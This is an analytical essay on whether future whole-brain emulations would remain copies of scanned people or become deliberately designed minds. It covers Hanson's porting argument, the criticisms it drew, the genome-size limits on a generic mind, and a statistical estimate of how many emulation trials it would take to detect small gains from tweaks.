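# Whole-Brain Emulations: Copied from Human Brains or Deliberately Designed?

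## What a brain emulation is, and what counts as copied or designed

A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces the signal processing of one particular human brain, closely enough that the software behaves as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and connections, and run the model. Nobody has done this for a human. The idea has long appeared in science fiction, usually under the name "uploading", and it also has a small technical literature. Later writers draw on Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford of neuroscientists, computing specialists and others.

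An emulation begins as a copy of a particular person. Once the mind is stored as a file, its owner could alter its abilities or motives, or splice it with other minds. Engineers could also use the brain's working principles to build a machine that is not copied from anyone. Machine minds derived from brains might therefore remain near-exact copies of people who once lived, or they might become designed minds that no human ever had.

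A world with emulations in it is easier to forecast if they are copied from humans than if they are designed. The economist Robin Hanson calls emulations "ems", and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he forecasts their wages, cities, laws and marriages by applying standard results from the social and physical sciences. The social results come from studying humans. They apply to ems because an em, on his definition, has the mental habits and style of the person scanned, and because he assumes that brains will stay too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise an em usefully, "beyond a limited set of tweaks". Without that assumption the forecast loses much of its support, because what economists know about how people respond to low pay is little help in predicting a mind whose designer chose its response. Hanson accepts this limit in an earlier essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he wrote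 that the era he was describing would end once people could modify minds substantially, and that he found it particularly hard to project any further.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's aims, and would push developers towards risky alterations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the roadmap, doubts that good copies will come first. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he expects the attempt to lead to machines that merely resemble brains. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), complains that Hanson tacitly treats ems as "just as human as you or me", when a truly agnostic author would have given about half the book to biological humans. The blogger Scott Alexander, an admirer of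 Hanson, reviewed the same book on Slate Star Codex (*Book Review*, 2016).

### Scanning, translating and running a brain

The first step in emulation is to scan a brain. In the version that Sandberg and Bostrom consider most likely, technicians preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices and image the slices under microscopes, which destroys the original. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the workshop's consensus was that a scan would have to resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes can resolve that much detail, but they reveal little about the tissue's chemical state. In 2008 it was still unknown whether a neuroscientist could work out what a synapse (the junction between two neurons) does from its shape alone. If that isn't possible, emulation needs some new kind of scanner.

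Next, software has to turn the images into a working model. It corrects distortions, fills gaps, traces each fibre, and identifies the synapses and cell types to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. A working model also needs information about how the neurons behave. Biologists published the full wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but more than twenty years later Sandberg and Bostrom still listed the detailed electrical behaviour of those neurons among the missing information.

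An emulation also needs a model of each type of brain cell, describing how it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how its internal state changes as it does so. Software would match every cell in the map to the right model and set the model's parameters from the scan. Besides electrical firing, the models have to cover chemical signaling and the way synapses strengthen and weaken with use. By 2008 researchers knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it probably crucial to capture all of these interactions, since they affect mood, learning and perception. They did not think anyone would need to understand how the parts together produce thought, which is why Hanson compares the job to porting software from one machine to another.

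Running the model takes memory, processing power and very fast links between processors. A human emulation meant to last also needs a body, virtual or robotic, and some surroundings, because people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a virtual environment convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a minuscule fraction of what they expected the brain emulation itself to need.

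### How faithful the copy has to be

In the roadmap's usage a simulation mimics a system's outward results, whereas an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict version. Take a system whose state *x* changes by a rule *f* and produces output by a rule *g*, given inputs *I*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. A program that learned from a lawyer's files to draft letters exactly as she does might pass the first test but would fail the second.

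Taken literally, the definition is too strict for any brain model to meet. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error can grow until the model no longer behaves like the original. But real brains keep thinking despite their noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated lawyer, for example, would have to do something the original might well have done, but not exactly what the original would have done.

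It is uncertain how much biological detail an emulation needs. The roadmap ranks eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of information processing at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Level 4 represents the firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. More detailed models need more computing power, but less detailed ones require the modeller to understand what larger and more complicated parts do. In an informal poll, workshop participants generally settled around levels 4 to 6, though two were more optimistic about coarser models and two thought that protein complexes, at levels 8 and 9, might matter at least at first. John Fiala, a participant, thought level 4 was the likely minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual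 brain.

All of this assumes what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that below some level, the details no longer affect behavior at larger scales. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and fades without following each atom, but they cannot do the same for a turbulent fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains turn out to be like turbulence in this respect.

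The roadmap also ranks degrees of success. A complete parts list, a complete scan and a database joining the two are milestones but do not yet count as emulations. The next level is a model that produces basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation then shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans learn, but does not reproduce a particular person. An "individual" emulation is more like the original brain in its activity than like any other brain, and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The three criteria beyond these are whether the emulation can fill a human social role such as a job, whether it is conscious, and whether it is the same person as the original. The roadmap does not examine these three or settle how they relate to the earlier ones. The job criterion matters most for economic forecasts, and a generic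 emulation that could learn a trade might meet it as well as a faithful copy of a tradesman.

### Copying, saved states and speed

An emulation's state at any moment is data, so an operator with spare hardware can copy it to a second machine. The two minds start with identical memories and diverge as their experiences differ. All the emulations copied from one scanned person make up a clan. The operator can also store a state and restart it later. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so they would lose very little memory in an accident. He also expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after finishing a short task. Shulman describes how an employer might exploit this by saving a worker's state when she is freshest, starting a new copy from that state for each job, and deleting the copy when the job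 is done. He thinks this method might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so.

An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it, so at 1,000 times human speed, one calendar year contains 1,000 subjective years. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, probably from about a millionth of human speed up to a million times it. A subjective hour would then cost about the same at any speed in that range. Sandberg and Bostrom thought even early emulations would likely run close to real time, though they would run slower than a brain if computing power were scarce. Speed also limits how far apart the computers running one emulation can be. To match the shortest delays between regions of a living brain, they could be no more than 300 kilometres apart, or 300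 metres at 1,000 times human speed.

A world that used all these powers would look very strange, but none of them changes the content of a mind. A thousand emulations started from one scan of a lawyer, each thinking a thousand times faster than the original, would all still have that lawyer's mind.

### From copy to design

Hanson's 1994 essay used a contract lawyer as its example of an upload, and she can illustrate the whole range of cases. If she is run as scanned, she is an unaltered copy, and only her later experience changes her, though there may be a lot of it. Hanson thinks ems would grow inflexible with experience and stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries, which at 1,000 times human speed is a few calendar months.

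A firm could also test many lawyers, scan the most productive, train one copy for years and then copy the result. Hanson expects selection on this scale, with most wages going to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members are about as elite as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. In 1994 he expected lenders to seek out the few capable people with the "most extreme and pliable values". The resulting population could be very unlike the human average, but nobody would have altered anyone in it. Selection changes which human minds are common, but a workforce of a billion copies of one workaholic is still a human workforce, and what psychologists know about workaholics still applies to it. Emulations that have been selected and trained therefore still count as copied, however odd the society they produce.

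Suppose the firm now gives the lawyer the software equivalent of a stimulant. This is a tweak, a small change that its makers can find useful without understanding how the whole mind works. People take stimulants and antidepressants without becoming someone else, and a tweaked lawyer likewise remains a copy. But there is no sharp line between tweaks and larger changes. Hanson's scenario allows for 1,000 useful tweaks. Shulman imagines developers testing a range of interventions on copies, from simulated drugs to simulated neurosurgery to simulated genetic changes.

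Engineers might also make structural edits, such as enlarging the brain regions that the lawyer uses for language, removing her wish for children, or reducing her to a partial mind that reads clauses and does little else. Hanson thinks ems in the era he describes might have some brain regions expanded or reduced, and weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting, but he considers it unlikely that they would completely lose any big human capacity.

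The line between copied and designed belongs somewhere among these edits. An emulation counts as designed once someone has deliberately changed its abilities, motives or structure so much that it no longer has the mind of the person scanned. Hanson's 1994 forecast stops near this point, since he gave merging distinct copies and splitting off "partials" as examples of changes that would end the era it covers.

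Minds built from several brains also count as designed. A developer might combine the lawyer's knowledge of contracts with another person's patience, or remove whatever is particular to her and keep a generic human mind that can learn any trade. Every part of such a mind would come from human tissue, but no person has ever had the whole. Brain-like AI goes further and is not an emulation, because it is designed from the start without copying the lawyer or anyone else. Bostrom describes this "neuromorphic" approach as borrowing elements from biology without full biological realism.

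No single step in this series turns a copy into a design. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, similarly wrote in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) that copying a brain in detail and inferring useful principles from it lie on a continuum, and that growing understanding could make emulations cheaper to run before anyone has a complete one. A later reading group post, *Superintelligence 18*, asks whether the first working emulation would copy low-level function alone or make heavy use of cognitive neuroscience. The second kind would be based partly on its makers' theories and partly on the lawyer's brain. Even a plain copy may have generic parts. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that emulated brains might all use one standard spinal cord and learn to control it over some months of subjective time.

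The roadmap's test for an individual emulation also doesn't settle the hard cases. A heavily edited emulation of a lawyer could pass because she still resembles her original more than she resembles anyone else. A more useful test is whether we can still predict what the emulation will do from what we know about people in general and about this person in particular. This test is also a matter of degree, and an emulation might fail it after a hundred tweaks that were each harmless alone.

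A copy can also be changed by accident. Bostrom thinks it likely that the technology would yield "a distorted human-ish mind" before it could preserve anyone's beliefs, desires and personality. Hanson, too, expected early models to fail on details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, and thought that most of these failures would go mad or attempt suicide. A lawyer who wakes from a bad scan without her sense of caution is a failed copy. She is no longer the person scanned, but nobody designed her. Forecasts based on human behaviour may go wrong for her just as they would for a designed mind, but her makers may not know how to repeat the change in another brain. If the firm noticed that the reckless lawyer closed more deals, and kept her for that reason, it would have started to choose the change rather than merely cause it.

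## Why a brain might be copied before it is understood

Hanson expects emulations to remain much like the people scanned because he thinks engineers will be able to copy a brain long before they can redesign one. He argues that copying a brain requires good descriptions of its small parts, whereas redesigning it requires knowing how those parts together produce a mind, which he expects to take much longer to learn. He made this argument in 1994 and relied on it again in *The Age of Em*, which he revised in 2018.

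### The porting argument

In 1994 Hanson guessed that computers might match the brain's processing power before anyone knew how to program them to think. Computers keep getting more powerful, but designing an intelligent system from scratch may be among the hardest tasks engineers ever take on.

Hanson then supposed that neuroscientists find a "good enough" model of each kind of small brain unit, whether a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells. He thought such models should exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances. He conceded they might be hard to find.

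Technicians would next scan one brain and rebuild it out of these models. If each model is good enough, Hanson argued, the rebuilt brain should respond to inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original, though it may differ in the details. No one has to know how the brain stores a memory or weighs a decision. Hanson likened this to porting software, which means moving it to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program she doesn't understand as long as she understands its programming language, and the cell models correspond to that language.

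Hanson used a slightly different comparison in an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Someone who wants an old program on a new computer can watch the program run, guess how it works and write a new one to match. She can also write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Hanson proposes the second approach for brains.

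Without understanding the brain's larger organisation, people could copy a brain but could not make major changes to it. In 1994 Hanson expected that people might surround themselves with electronic aids but would keep much the same motives and abilities inside. He noted that evolution, too, has mostly left the brain's old complex systems alone and wrapped new ones around them. In *The Age of Em* this became the assumption that emulations allow only "a limited set of tweaks". The limit is not especially tight, since Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double IQ before returns diminish, according to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor. The reviewer still counts the opacity of emulations among the book's most uncertain assumptions.

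Hanson could be wrong if cell models are not enough to make a working copy, or if the whole brain is easier to understand than he thinks.

### Whether cell models are enough

The technology writer Timothy Lee argued in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* that Hanson had misunderstood his own analogy. Programmers can port only software they understand in some detail, so Lee thought Hanson must have meant emulation. But one computer can emulate another because people designed both. The designers' specification lists which features of the machine matter, so whoever writes the emulator can ignore the rest. The brain has no such specification, so a modeller has to guess which details matter, and Lee expected small errors in the guesses to compound, as they do in weather forecasts.

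Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that any device that turns input signals into output signals has far more physical properties than the signals use, and that it must keep those other properties from disturbing the signals in order to work. Brains should have this separation because evolution selected them to process signals, whereas the weather was not selected for any function. He noted as evidence that people go on thinking after a blow to the head, and that they can do most jobs on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. He also set a lower standard for emulations than Lee had assumed, because he thought one that worked as well as a person on mild drugs could replace human workers in most of the economy.

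This is a good reply to the weather comparison, but evolution may not separate signals from everything else as cleanly as an engineer would. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias cited Adrian Thompson, who used artificial evolution to design circuits on a reconfigurable chip. One of these circuits depended on stray electrical effects that a normal circuit diagram would leave out. If neurons depend on their surroundings in the same way, a model that included only their recognised signals would fail. However, Thompson evolved that circuit on a single chip, so nothing selected against reliance on the chip's quirks. Brains are probably more robust, because they have had to survive fevers, blows and changes of diet. It is less clear whether they are robust enough to survive the replacement of every cell by an approximation.

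Hanson's other evidence was the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. Lee replied in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011) that engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and that they built a device to do this in their own way rather than scanning an ear and copying it. Lee is right. Artificial ears show that a rough replacement can be good enough, but their makers understood the function first, and Hanson says brain copiers can skip that step.

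In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 program predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories can measure them, which weakens Lee's main example. He had written that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes, because the general problem is computationally intractable. A commenter objected that the hardest cases of such a problem are a poor guide to typical ones. AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures instead of following the physics of folding step by step. Modellers might similarly fit cell models to recordings without a complete account of the cell's chemistry, though they would need rich recordings from every type of brain cell.

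Lee also thought Hanson had changed his position, since finding the brain's important signals requires understanding the brain in some detail. But the 1994 essay had already required a model of each small unit. Hanson repeated in his reply that he needed decent signal models of each cell type and nothing above that level, and added that pretty good models of some cell types already existed.

A more basic complaint, in a 2012 Econlib post, is that Hanson's "standard theories" of minds as signal processors are tautologies rather than theories. This may matter for whether an emulation has a mind in the full sense, but it matters less to a firm that wants an emulation to draft contracts.

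### Old software that nobody can refactor

Hanson uses another comparison with software to explain why he thinks the whole brain will stay opaque. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, the instructions that the machine carries out. Hanson asks us to imagine dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago that do similar work and are available only as object code. Anyone with an emulator could run them, but it would be very hard to study them and write a clean, general financial program that did the same work. He thinks neuroscientists who wanted to build a generic mind from scanned brains would face the same problem.

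Hanson adds that software "rots" as people maintain it. Each new feature makes more of its parts depend on one another, until patching it again takes more work than rewriting it. Lemire (2015), who doubts that this is a law, distinguishes it from ordinary bit rot, in which a neglected program fails because the systems around it have changed. By Hanson's reasoning, a brain that evolution has modified for hundreds of millions of years should be extremely hard to alter.

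Programmers can refactor old code, which means reorganising its internals without changing what it does, or replace it piece by piece while it keeps running. Hanson discussed these methods with the podcast host Damien Filiatrault in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025). According to Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, he conceded that gradual replacement works but thought it only delays inevitable decay.

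Recent experience with old software supports half of Hanson's case. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) reports that a specialist in replacing old systems thinks moving the old code to a new platform should now always be the first step, because language models have made porting so much cheaper. Hanson expects the same order for brains, with the copy first and the redesign later. But the benefit the specialist sees in porting first is that a better environment makes further changes much cheaper. If that held for brains, a scanned brain would be easier to change than a living one, since engineers could pause it, inspect any part and rerun it from the same state. The comparison is limited because people wrote the old code, and the language models that port it have learned from a great deal of similar code, while no such library exists for brains.

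### Smigrodzki's case for a generic mind

Rafal Smigrodzki challenged the software comparison on the Extropy mailing list in June 2016, in a thread called *Critical take on The Age of Em*. He thought scientists could work out the general plan of the human mind and build a generic emulation from it, without any one person's accumulated clutter.

Smigrodzki's central claim was that brains organise themselves. Programmers wrote the old financial software line by line, but a brain produces the detailed structure that holds a person's memories by applying basic principles to generic hardware and whatever input it receives. He said the principles are orders of magnitude smaller than the structure they produce, so an engineer needs to know only a small number of them. Hanson answered that some software also learns, usually by statistical methods, and that someone with only the object code of dozens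 of old statistics programs would be just as stuck. He added that object code can be much larger than its source for other reasons, and that Smigrodzki did not know whether the brain works by a few principles alone or also needs a mass of other detail.

Smigrodzki also argued that brains are modular in a way that object code is not. He cited brain–machine interfaces, in which a few hundred electrodes and some software move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum, the spinal cord and other structures. He thought that, with access to the state of every cell, an emulation could keep its most important memories and attitudes and discard the rest. Hanson replied that one example did not show that brains are more modular than most software. He said that calling brains a different type of software, and therefore much easier to modify, "sounds like wishful thinking".

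The electrode example is rather weak because it provides little evidence about whether a lawyer's patience can be separated from her caution. A limb interface of this kind reads signals from the part of the brain that directs movement, and engineers can check those signals against the movement the person is trying to make. Another reader commenting on Overcoming Bias suggested that biology often spreads one function over many parts and gives one part many functions, which would make clean removal difficult.

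Smigrodzki made a better argument about documentation. He wrote that old source code comes with programmers' comments, whereas whole scientific disciplines describe human brains at many levels, and these will have advanced enormously by the time anyone can make an emulation. Hanson does not answer this in his message, which is a serious gap because his scenario requires neuroscientists to learn enough to model every type of brain cell but little that is useful about how the cells work together.

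One of Hanson's replies also counts against his own argument. Smigrodzki had said that ordinary software is written in many different languages, whereas emulations would differ only slightly from one another. Hanson answered that nobody knows whether the many parts of the brain all use the same "language". If they don't, a generic mind would be harder to design. But the porting argument depends on engineers knowing the language, so each additional language would also mean more work for the people making copies.

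### What the size of the genome shows

Smigrodzki gave no figures for his claim about principles, but the size of the human genome allows a rough check. The genome contains about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes.

An adult brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. Specifying which of 100 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes 37 bits, so a plain list of destinations would fill about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome. Most connections are local, and a list that used this fact would be shorter. But even one bit per synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome.

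The genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram of the adult brain. It must contain rules for growing a brain, while experience and chance determine the rest. Smigrodzki is right to this extent, since the inherited plan is far smaller than the finished structure. The part for the brain is smaller still, because much of the genome does other work or possibly none.

But 775 megabytes is more than a few principles. Printed at one letter per base pair, the genome would be about as long as a thousand Bibles. Biologists have had nearly all of it since 2003 and still cannot work out from it how a brain thinks. The genome acts only through cell chemistry and embryonic development, and changing one gene can alter many tissues. Anyone redesigning a mind by editing the genetic rules would have to trace those effects through every stage, or grow the result and see what happened.

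The rules would also be of little use for altering a particular adult. The lawyer's knowledge of contracts is in her synapses, not in the genome. Someone who understood the rules might grow a generic newborn mind in software, but would then have to bring it up. This would not trouble Smigrodzki much, since he wanted a generic mind, and its owner could train it once and copy it as often as she liked. The size comparison does show that a designer need not deal with 10^14 separate details, as someone editing an adult brain might have to, but the rules behind those details could still be hard to understand.

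### Engineers have seldom copied biology

In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander doubted that engineers would reach machine minds by copying brains. He argued that engineers had built working cars, aeroplanes and power stations before anyone understood the relevant biology. Carmakers used the physics of combustion instead of imitating the proteins in muscle. Birds inspired the Wright brothers, but their aeroplane did not flap its wings. Power stations run on coal or uranium, not on the chemical cycle by which living cells release energy. Alexander added that even slavish copying is very hard. Nobody was yet sure how much small molecules or glial cells (brain cells that are not neurons) matter to thought, and in 2016 even models of a tiny worm were disappointing.

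Hanson does not address the historical examples in his published reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*. He calls the likelihood of his scenario an auxiliary topic and claims less expertise on it than on what would follow from cheap emulations. He does argue that the brain's existing parts arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start again.

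A defender of Hanson could add that Alexander's engineers knew what they wanted their machines to do, such as move along a road or stay in the air, and had a physical theory of how to do it. Hanson's 1994 essay assumes that nobody has a comparable theory of thinking, and without one, engineers have more reason to copy the brain. Hanson's own examples don't support this argument, because they are replacements for organs such as ears, whose function engineers already understood.

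Large language models weaken this defence. Their makers trained networks on enormous amounts of text, without copying a brain or starting from a theory of thinking, and the resulting systems can now port the kind of legacy code that Hanson compares to a brain. A third method can therefore do much useful work without a brain scan or an understanding of the mind. Its success is roughly what Alexander's examples would lead one to expect.

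His examples, however, apply only to what a machine does. An aeroplane doesn't have to copy a particular bird, but a person who hopes to survive as an emulation needs a copy of her own brain. A commenter on Lee's post expected demand for immortality to drive computing much more strongly than demand for communication had. People might therefore still copy brains before fully understanding them, even if other machine minds came first. Capable machines would then already be available to study the first copies.

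### What debugging would teach

The first attempts at emulation will almost certainly fail. Suppose the lawyer's emulation has a seizure as soon as it starts. To fix it, the developers have to find out what went wrong, which teaches them how the brain works. By the time the emulation can do a day's work, they may know enough to redesign it, and Hanson's long period of copies that nobody understands would never begin.

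Two commenters on blog posts about emulation came close to this objection. One wrote on Overcoming Bias that the more a modeller understands, the more detail she can discard, and that someone who understood everything could build an AI. The other, commenting on Lee's reply, thought that engineers would have to know the brain's architecture before they could build hardware that could receive a ported brain, and that AI built on the same principles would therefore come first.

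The best reply is that developers can do much of their testing on small pieces of the brain. They can give a model cell and a living cell of the same type the same inputs, compare the outputs, and then move on to small pieces of tissue. When they find a fault, they learn about that cell type, not about how people reason. Similarly, someone writing an emulator for an old games console can check it against the original chip, one instruction at a time, without knowing anything about the games.

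But some faults would appear only when the whole brain was running. Hanson himself expected early models to fail on things like the hormonal regulation of emotion, and testing single cells would not reveal that a mind will fall into despair after a week. To repair that fault, the developers would have to find out which signal was missing and how it affects mood. That is knowledge about the whole brain, but it does not require a theory of how the brain produces moods. Doctors without such a theory know that too little thyroid hormone can cause depression, and they treat it by replacing the hormone. Developers would likewise know enough to make useful tweaks well before they knew enough to create a new design.

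A failed emulation is also hard to learn from, because its makers can't easily tell which of its oddities come from the brain and which come from their own mistakes. They would learn much more from the first one that worked. As Alexander noted in his Slate Star Codex review, researchers could then run controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same person and reload any that died. So the debugging objection does little to show that a brain must be understood before it can be copied. It counts more against Hanson's further assumption that brains will remain poorly understood after the first copies exist. He expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two on the calendar, but its faster inhabitants would experience thousands of years in that time, and some of them would presumably be neuroscientists.

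## How emulations could be altered by trial and error

Developers could start changing emulations before neuroscientists can explain the brain. They could try changes more or less blindly, see which copies worked better, and build on those. Farmers bred better wheat and sheep this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Shulman described a version of the method for emulations in 2010. If the method works well, emulations could change a great deal even while brains remain as hard to understand as Hanson expects.

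### Shulman's procedure

The developers begin with a saved state, perhaps of the contract lawyer on a good morning. They start thousands or millions of copies from it and treat groups of them differently. In Shulman's first example, each group is taught by a different method, and the developers then test them all. They use the methods or copies that did best to build the template for the next generation, and they delete the rest to free the computers for another round.

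Shulman then applies the same procedure to changes in the emulation software. He expects most of these changes to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. He considers deletion essential because a firm that had to keep running every failed copy would soon have no computers left for new trials.

Keeping the best copy makes sense in education, because the copy that learned the most will retain what it learned. Hanson expects emulations to want trainees whose productivity varies a lot and workers whose productivity varies little, presumably because only the best trainees get copied. But copies treated identically will also score differently by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 10%, the best of 1,000 such copies will beat the average by about 30% through luck alone, and new copies of it will do no better than the others. To find out whether a software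 change works, developers have to compare the average scores of groups with and without it, then keep the change if it helps rather than keep the top-scoring copy.

Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that brain research today is limited mainly because it is hard to do anything inside a living brain without killing the patient, and because governments would object to anyone who tried. He thinks emulation would remove both limits. Emulation would also make trials better controlled. A doctor testing a drug has to compare different people, or the same person on different days, and that person may have slept badly before one test or learned something from the first. Two copies started from the same saved state would differ at the start only in the treatment they receive, and they would not have to be told which group they are in.

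### What developers could change

Shulman discusses simulated drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes, and Hanson discusses making brain regions larger or smaller. All of these changes have counterparts in living people, so we know something about how large their effects are likely to be.

Developers would imitate a drug by changing how much of a neurotransmitter the model's cells release, or how quickly they clear it away. This requires an emulation detailed enough to track chemical concentrations. In a coarser one, developers would have to imitate the drug's effect on neurons' firing instead. Alexander, a psychiatrist, expects such tweaks to be much stronger and more versatile than pills, because an emulation has no body to harm and developers could treat only one small region. He thinks many of the mental side effects of stimulants come from regions unrelated to concentration.

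Some of these tweaks would need little research. Hanson thinks developers might find one with effects like castration's, perhaps with a switch the emulation controls. Alexander replied that he could produce such effects today with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil.

The gains from existing drugs are modest, though. In trials on healthy adults, stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil have usually raised cognitive test scores by only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. In a job where workers' output has a standard deviation of 20%, a similar shift would raise output by 2% to 4%. Stimulants help more when people are tired, but a firm that can always restart a rested copy would not need them for that.

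Simulated surgery could silence a region, cut a connection or stimulate a group of cells. Surgeons do these things to treat illnesses such as epilepsy, but they have not found an operation that makes healthy people cleverer. Simulated genetic changes might alter an ion channel in every cell of one type, as a gene variant would. However, many variants act while the brain is growing, and changing the cells of an adult emulation would not repeat that growth. Single variants also have very little effect. Geneticists have linked more than a thousand common ones to how long people stay in education, and a typical one is associated with a week or two of extra schooling.

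A developer could try enlarging brain regions, but brain volume and IQ have a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 across people, so volume accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in IQ. The developer would also have to decide what to connect the new cells to.

All this suggests that most single tweaks would have small effects. It doesn't rule out large ones, because Alexander describes adjusting one chemical in one region at will, which no pill or gene variant can do.

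### Whether anyone already knows a useful change

Readers of *The Age of Em* have argued online about how much the search for better emulations would have to rely on random changes. One reader recalled Hanson as saying that brains are too fragile for random changes to help, and that nobody understands them well enough to choose better ones. This reader thought brains were tougher, since people can function after losing a hemisphere, and electrical stimulation already seems to improve performance at some narrow tasks. When the two had discussed the matter, Hanson did not seem very confident that trial and error would fail to make emulations much more intelligent, but he doubted that such gains would dramatically affect their society.

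Another reader thought it absurd that engineers could know enough to emulate a brain but not enough to improve it, and compared this to building a perfect replica of a car with no idea how it works. The reader suggested that developers could add branches to dendrites, the fibres on which neurons receive signals, because some gene variants associated with intelligence increase this branching. The reply was Hanson's porting argument, which answers the car comparison but not the suggestion about dendrites.

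I think the second reader is right that useful leads already exist. But someone would still have to decide where each new branch goes and which neurons connect to it, and the gene variants don't show how to do that in an adult. The brain's resilience also helps less than the first reader supposed. A brain that can cope with losing half its tissue would probably survive most tweaks, which makes trials safer, but it may also compensate for changes that would otherwise have helped. A short test could also reject a change that the brain would eventually have learned to use, since a child who loses a hemisphere may need months or years to regain skills.

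How well developers can choose which changes to try also depends on how easy the emulation's internals are to understand. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* contrasts a vast list of numbered neurons and the types of synapse that join them with an emulation that looks like ordinary source code. The second kind has sensible names for its parts, such as "value function", and keeps one person's life experience in separate tables of illegible numbers. A developer could pick one of these named parts and change it, but with the list of neurons she would have to guess, although she would know from anatomy which neurons belong to which region.

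### How much testing a small gain needs

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much work the procedure involves. Suppose a firm has 10,000 candidate tweaks, each of which raises one of 200 neuromodulators in one of 50 brain regions. Ten of the tweaks raise the lawyer's output by 1%, and the rest do nothing. Each trial lasts one subjective hour, and a single copy's output in that hour has a standard deviation of 10%.

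The firm wants an 80% chance of noticing a real gain, and it accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none. If σ is the standard deviation and δ is the gain, the number of copies it needs in each group is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² = 2 × 7.84 × (10/1)² ≈ 1,570

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With about 1,600 copies for each of the 10,000 tweaks, the first round takes 16 million runs, or roughly 1,800 subjective years.

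This round should find about 8 of the 10 good tweaks. But 5% of the 9,990 useless ones, about 500, will also differ from the untreated group by chance. Half of those will look harmful, and the firm can drop them. That leaves 8 real gains among about 250 false ones, and the firm can't tell which are which. The false ones will appear to add about 0.8% each. A firm that applied all 258 would expect its lawyers' output to rise more than eightfold, but it would rise by only about 8%.

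It therefore needs a second round. With 258 candidates left, it can use four times as many copies for each and a much stricter threshold, such as one chance in 1,000. It would then keep nearly all of the 8 and probably none of the others, using about a tenth as many copies in total as the first round.

Ten independent gains of 1% would raise output by about 10% (1.01¹⁰). A hundred would multiply it by 2.7, but at this rate the firm would have to test about 125,000 candidates to find them. If each of the 1,000 useful tweaks in Hanson's scenario added an independent 1%, they would multiply output by about 21,000, far more than in the world he describes. Most of his tweaks must therefore overlap, suit only certain jobs, or add much less. If 1,000 tweaks together doubled output, the average one would add about 0.07%. Halving the size of a gain quadruples the number of copies needed to detect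 it, so the firm would need more than 300,000 copies to detect a gain that small.

The firm could make the test smaller by pairing each treated copy with an untreated one and giving both the same hour of work. If three-quarters of the variance came from differences between tasks, comparing these pairs would cut the number needed in each group from 1,600 to about 400.

The early rounds might also go much better than in this example, because the first emulations are likely to have faults that developers can repair. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, worries that the first emulations in wide use may not be mentally stable. If a badly modelled hormone had been reducing the lawyer's output, correcting it might raise her output by 20%, and developers could detect a gain that large with only a handful of copies.

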